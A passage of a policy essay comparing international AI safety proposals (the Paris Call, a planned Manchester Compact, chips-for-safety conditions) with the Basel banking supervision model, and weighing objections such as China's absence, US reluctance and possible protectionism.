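That last idea is close to the "Chips for Peace" plan that Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024 on the law and national security website Lawfare, and to Mustafa Suleyman's suggestion that chip buyers should accept minimum safety standards. It is the only current idea with an obvious penalty, because the supplier can hold back the next shipment. But the standards Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention for it concern security, and a well-guarded data centre can still produce a dangerous model.

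Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for the compact: humans can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check them, and AI serves the public good. The AI Security Institute is to publish draft standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting this ahead of its own AI law. That may help the diplomacy, but it means Britain is asking other countries to accept checks it has not yet written into its own law.

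The first version of the Paris Call of 9 November, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), listed six governments and ten companies as signatories and remained open to others. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bahrain is the only Gulf state on either list, and neither includes Malaysia, Singapore or the UAE.

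Much of the Paris Call would suit a system of home supervision. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. But outside testing applies only where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text does not specify which country's authority oversees a developer that works in several, and it has no deadlines or penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The wording was also unsettled, since the Dutch copy includes verification among the urgent priorities and the Canadian one leaves it out.

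| Proposal | State on 5 December 2026 | Binding duties | What happens to those who ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie's coalition | A think tank's idea | None | Possibly worse access to chips |
| Chips in return for safety | Some security conditions on chip licences, none requiring safety tests | None on model safety | The supplier could refuse more chips |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for 2027, no text | None | Not decided |
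| Paris Call | Signed | None, only promises | Bad publicity |
| Basel standards of 1992, for comparison | In use | None in international law, but national laws applied them | Other countries could refuse the bank |

None of the AI proposals contains a binding duty, but they could still have force. The Basel standards weren't a treaty either, and national supervisors enforced them using their existing power to refuse licences. The signatories of the Paris Call could give it similar force without rewording it if each passed a law denying large amounts of compute, or access to its market, to developers whose home state did not supervise them.

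### Objections

AI has few shared safety standards and no number like the 8% ratio. Compute is easy to count, but the amount used to build a model is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. In November, the AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for making sure that a model always behaves as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*), so a supervisor couldn't certify that a model will.

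I think this objection is right about certification but weaker against supervision. Banks had whole-group supervision from 1983 and a common capital ratio only from 1988, so supervisors agreed on who should supervise a bank before they agreed on what counted as safe. AI supervisors could likewise begin by checking whether developers ran the tests they promised, reported incidents and guarded their weights. The capital ratio also shows why regulators shouldn't expect too much from a number. From the late 1990s the Committee let banks use their own models to calculate some of their required capital. By the peak of the financial crisis many people no longer believed the ratios banks reported, and the Committee later limited how far those models could reduce the requirement. AI safety measures could lose credibility in the same way, because developers currently write most of their own safety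 assessments.

China is a bigger obstacle. The Group of Ten included the home countries of most of the world's large international banks, so the Committee could begin with most of the states it needed. An AI group without China would leave out the home of the strongest open-weight models. Other governments would also have to judge whether Chinese supervision was adequate, and it is hard to imagine Washington agreeing that it was or Beijing admitting foreign inspectors. China did not sign the Paris Call, but it is in the G20, so the Manchester Compact could in principle include it. Beijing has also proposed its own world AI organisation. A group without China could still set terms for Chinese developers that rent compute in member states, but it would do little about those that train in China.

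The United States is reluctant too. At the G20 summit in November 2025, India called for a global compact on AI, which conflicted with the American position of rejecting "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" of the technology, according to Deccan Herald. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* reports that G20 ministers have since backed the American push to avoid new regulators. The Basel model should be easier for Washington to accept than most because the Basel Committee does not regulate banks itself and leaves all powers with national supervisors, but it does require countries to have those supervisors.

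Finally, governments could use safety supervision against foreign competitors. The 1988 accord was partly meant to stop banks from gaining an advantage through lower capital requirements, and many Japanese bankers thought it was aimed at them. Zagaris (1992), in *Basle Committee on Banking Supervision Issues New Standards for International Bank Operations*, expected the 1992 rules to put the main pressure on small jurisdictions. *The Basel Committee and Global Governance*, a paper for the G24 group of developing countries, argued that a body created for ten rich states should not set near-obligatory rules for the whole world unless it was reformed.

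Countries that host AI compute have more reason to be suspicious of safety rules than offshore banking centres had, because the November 2026 chip rule already exempts companies with American headquarters from the licences that their Malaysian and Singaporean competitors need. A safety rule with the same exemption would look like protection for Amazon and Microsoft. One safeguard is to assess a company's home supervisor and ignore its nationality. Another is to let members review each other. Between 2012 and 2016 the Basel Committee examined how every member, including the United States, had applied its capital rules, and many members changed their regulations as a result. A similar review for AI would first have to establish who supervises the developers in California.
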